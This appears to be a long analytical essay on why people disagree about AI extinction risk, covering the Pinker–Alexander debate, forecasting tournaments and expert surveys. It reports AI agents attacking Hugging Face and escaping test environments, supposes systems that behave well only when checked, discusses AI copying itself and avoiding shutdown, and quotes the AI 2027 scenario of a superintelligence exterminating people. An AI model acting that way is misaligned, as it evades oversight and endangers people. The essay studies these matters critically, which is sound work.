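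Newport draws almost the opposite lesson from the same incident. Software developers use ordinary AI agents every day with few problems, he writes, but OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released large numbers of agents into a poorly secured environment. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway, hoping one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. If he is right, the incident was a case of familiar negligence that a more careful company could have avoided. A reader objected that companies have to test such agents because competitors and hostile states will use them anyway, and claimed that other developers' models had also escaped their test environments.

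This disagreement resembles what Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty, one of the popular arguments they examined along with the distraction argument. With its premises written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems do only what people design them to do, ask them to do or carelessly allow.
2. Any catastrophe would therefore be the result of human failings.
3. The danger is therefore people, not AI.

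The problem is in the last step, because tracing a disaster to human failings doesn't make it less likely. If a dam collapses because its engineers were careless, the valley still floods. Knowing the cause does help people decide what to do, since better laws and management can reduce carelessness. It also gives them a reason to worry, because human failings are common. Pinker admits that he didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly, and he finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race come from the community that warned about the dangers.

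The other argument Swoboda and colleagues discuss is that an AI system would have to pass through many stages before it could cause a catastrophe, and that people could intervene at each. These checkpoints include training, testing, release and connection to important machinery. If there are five independent checkpoints and each catches 80 percent of dangerous systems, a dangerous system gets past all five with a probability of 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. But if 5 percent of dangerous systems can tell when they are being checked and behave well every time, the probability is at least 5 percent no matter how many checkpoints of the same kind there are.

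Checkpoints also need someone willing to act on a bad result. OpenAI failed to notice its agents' attack in July 2026, but in September it withheld its latest model over safety concerns, even though releasing it would have made money. That one decision does not show that companies will keep choosing safety over revenue when a competitor is ahead.

Better evidence would come from a record of who discovered each serious fault, how long it took and whether the repair lasted. The sceptics' confidence is justified if developers find nearly all the faults before release, but not if outsiders keep finding them after the damage is done. The time scale also matters, because people who expect dangerous AI in the 2050s can reasonably count on better safeguards than people who expect it in 2030.

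### Would losing control mean extinction?

In September, Gary Marcus published an article titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. He has long argued that humanity would be very hard to wipe out, because people are resourceful, genetically varied and spread across the planet. He has also often warned that AI could cause serious catastrophes, but he treats extinction as a separate and much less likely outcome.

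*AI 2027* attempts to answer the objection. In a passage quoted in Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a superintelligent system spends about three months covering the land with factories and solar panels before it decides people are in the way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

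The scenario includes drones on the assumption that a disease alone would probably leave someone alive. It therefore needs a system that can find scattered survivors and has a reason to hunt them. Instrumental convergence gives the system a reason to disable anyone who could switch it off, but a weaker reason to hunt a sailor who can't. A worried reader can answer that survivors might one day build a rival AI, or that the system could kill them without hunting them, by using the land and changing the climate for its own purposes.

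In the comments on Newport's essay, one reader complained that nobody explains how an AI without a body would kill everyone. Another replied that it could hack the systems that supply electricity, water, gas and communications, after which food would run out within weeks and most people would starve within months. Even if that is right, some people would survive, including farmers who already live without much of what these systems supply. This would be one of the worst disasters in history, but whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors could rebuild and regain control of their future.

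Marcus's objection would no longer help if humanity could permanently lose its power without dying out. People also disagree about how bad that loss would be, as the superforecasters and Carlsmith did over Carlsmith's sixth premise. More facts about AI could settle only part of that disagreement.

The disagreement also depends on the deadline. Jacob Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, so Marcus's denial directly contradicts his claim. Evan Hubinger spoke of the next ten years, which run to 2036, so someone could agree with Marcus about 2030 and with Hubinger about 2036. Pinker, writing only weeks before 2027 began, points out that *AI 2027* treated that year as the single most likely when it was released, though its median estimates were somewhat later. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, that will count against the scenario's forecast of the timing, but only slightly against the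 claim that people could lose control of such a system once it exists.

### Agreement about what to do

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research too, but also an international agreement to slow AI development. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) remarks that both men consider the technology dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

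The parody also quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". Alexander has put the probability of extinction at between one in five and one in three, and Carlsmith admitted that his estimate varied with his mood. But mocking these estimates can't settle the dispute over slowing down. Independent oversight is worth having even if only the dangers on Pinker's list are real. An international slowdown would be far more burdensome, so Alexander has to persuade people that systems much more capable than today's are coming soon enough to matter, and that the engineering Pinker recommends won't be ready for them.

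## What studies find about why people disagree

Pinker and Alexander still disagree after years of argument. Larger groups have also failed to agree, even when researchers gave them months to talk and prizes for good arguments. This may be because the two sides dispute particular premises, because they have different expectations about how the world works, or because one side hasn't heard the other's case.

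### A tournament built for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams and could win prizes for their written reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the institute also rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers.

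| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so they are now dated, although Carissa Véliz was still quoting the 0.38 percent in September 2026. Despite the low figure, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them to divide an extra 10,000 dollars among the various dangers.

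After four months of discussion, the people worried about AI and the sceptics had not changed each other's minds much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions that will not be settled soon enough to show anyone wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were. These findings count against the worried side, though the sceptics were just as hard to persuade.

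### How the AI predictions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
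| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. But the experts were less accurate on some other questions, such as the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The more accurate people were also no more or less worried about the long-term risks than the less accurate ones, so the results don't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

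The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of progress explains only part of their optimism. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Most of the gap must therefore come from what the two groups expect powerful AI to do and how they expect people to respond. The superforecasters who rated Carlsmith's premises also disagreed with him mainly about the later ones.

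### Had the sceptics heard the arguments?

Scott Alexander suggested that many participants in the tournament had hardly met the case for AI extinction before, and that a few months of discussing it alongside a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation with a smaller group of 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

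The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Even this larger change had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

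Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments is a poor explanation for the disagreement. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed one gap. The worried group began the summary of its own position by saying that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics left this point out when they summarised that position, although it is the one Soares pressed against Carlsmith.

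Most AI researchers have spent much less time on the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academics and about a tenth were AI safety researchers.

| Safety concept | Know it well or fairly well |
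|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (giving AI the goals people would have if they were wiser) | 8% |

Field found that 21 percent knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The abstract mistakenly describes the 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.

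People who knew AI safety concepts tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

His evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, who know the terms and work on these risks. People can also know the idea without knowing the term. Most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation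 and control.

Field also gave each respondent one of four texts at random: three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. He found no statistically significant effect from the warnings, which should have made some difference if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle. But a short excerpt is a weak test, and only 87 people continued past it.

A longer encounter did change some newcomers' views. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put common objections to him. Kestin and Soares (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median answer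 rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band.

Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Two people are too few to show a trend, since two random changes would both go down by chance a quarter of the time.

Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't, which counts against the idea that knowledge alone produces worry. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and the speaker was one of the two researchers. The survey also had no question about people's reasons. It shows that an hour with a capable advocate can persuade newcomers, but an advocate for a false claim can sometimes do that too.

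### Where the arguments divide

The sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 collaboration both expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about four things: how soon AI would far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

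The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of sceptic and worried participant by about 5 percent, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

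That is an average over both answers, so one answer could matter much more. Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of a worried forecaster who starts at 25 percent to show how informative a good question can be. There is a 20 percent chance of a result that would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent, and any other result would raise it to 29.7 percent. The average must still be 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), because if she expected the result to lower her estimate on balance, she should lower it now. For the same reason, two people whose estimates are far apart are unlikely to find a single question that both expect to bring them together.

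The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power harmfully. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but they said demonstrations would. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face only partly matches the demonstration described in the METR question, since Melanie Mitchell judged that OpenAI could have switched the agents off.

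Koçak and colleagues looked for points of disagreement in public conversation, using Lex Fridman's interview podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models split what the guests said about AI into premises and sorted these by type. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196. On existential risk, the researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that don't depend on another disagreement.

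| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest of the disagreement is over definitions. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy answers that people would get no second chance after an existential disaster.

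Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. That is a smaller difference than someone who calls the danger a stack of assumptions might expect.

The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of informed opinion, and people don't always give their real reasons in an interview. For about three quarters of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. Still, Koçak and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute used very different methods, and both found that people disagree mainly about how AI will behave and what will happen, and much less about values.

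### Different expectations about the world

Rosenberg and colleagues found a difference in outlook behind the disagreements over separate premises. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven others extinct. Neither group persuaded the other to give up its starting point.

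The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary thought this might follow from the group's position, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them, and that failing to persuade people with strong forecasting records is a bad sign. That reply is less convincing now that the superforecasters' predictions about AI have turned out poorly.

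Much of the disagreement was about time. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. The question about 2100 also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which people lived comfortably under permanent AI rule would not have counted. Several sceptics found their own numbers alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

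### Who chooses to study the risk

Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the collaboration, recommended some of the worried participants, and others came through effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The worried group was therefore not a random sample of experts. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey.

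Such selection can strongly affect the balance of opinion in a field. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument for AI risk and 100 find it convincing. Fifty of those 100 go on to study the risk, as do 9 of the other 900. The field then has 59 specialists, and 50 of them (85 percent) believe in the danger, even though 90 percent of the students were unconvinced.

Selection can work in the other direction too. People who think AI is dangerous may refuse to help build it, which would leave AI companies with less worried staff. Kestin and Soares mention career choice as one reason AI researchers' estimates may be too low. To separate the effect of learning about the risk from the effect of choosing to study it, researchers would have to follow people from before they first heard the argument, including those who lost interest.

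A critic's unfamiliarity with the literature doesn't make their objection wrong. Critics of astrology, for example, know far less about it than astrologers do. One of Field's respondents complained that a text they had read extrapolated "naively from a graph", and pointed out that if the trend towards smaller transistors continued forever, transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length in physics. Answering that objection requires discussing the trend, whether or not the respondent has heard of instrumental convergence.
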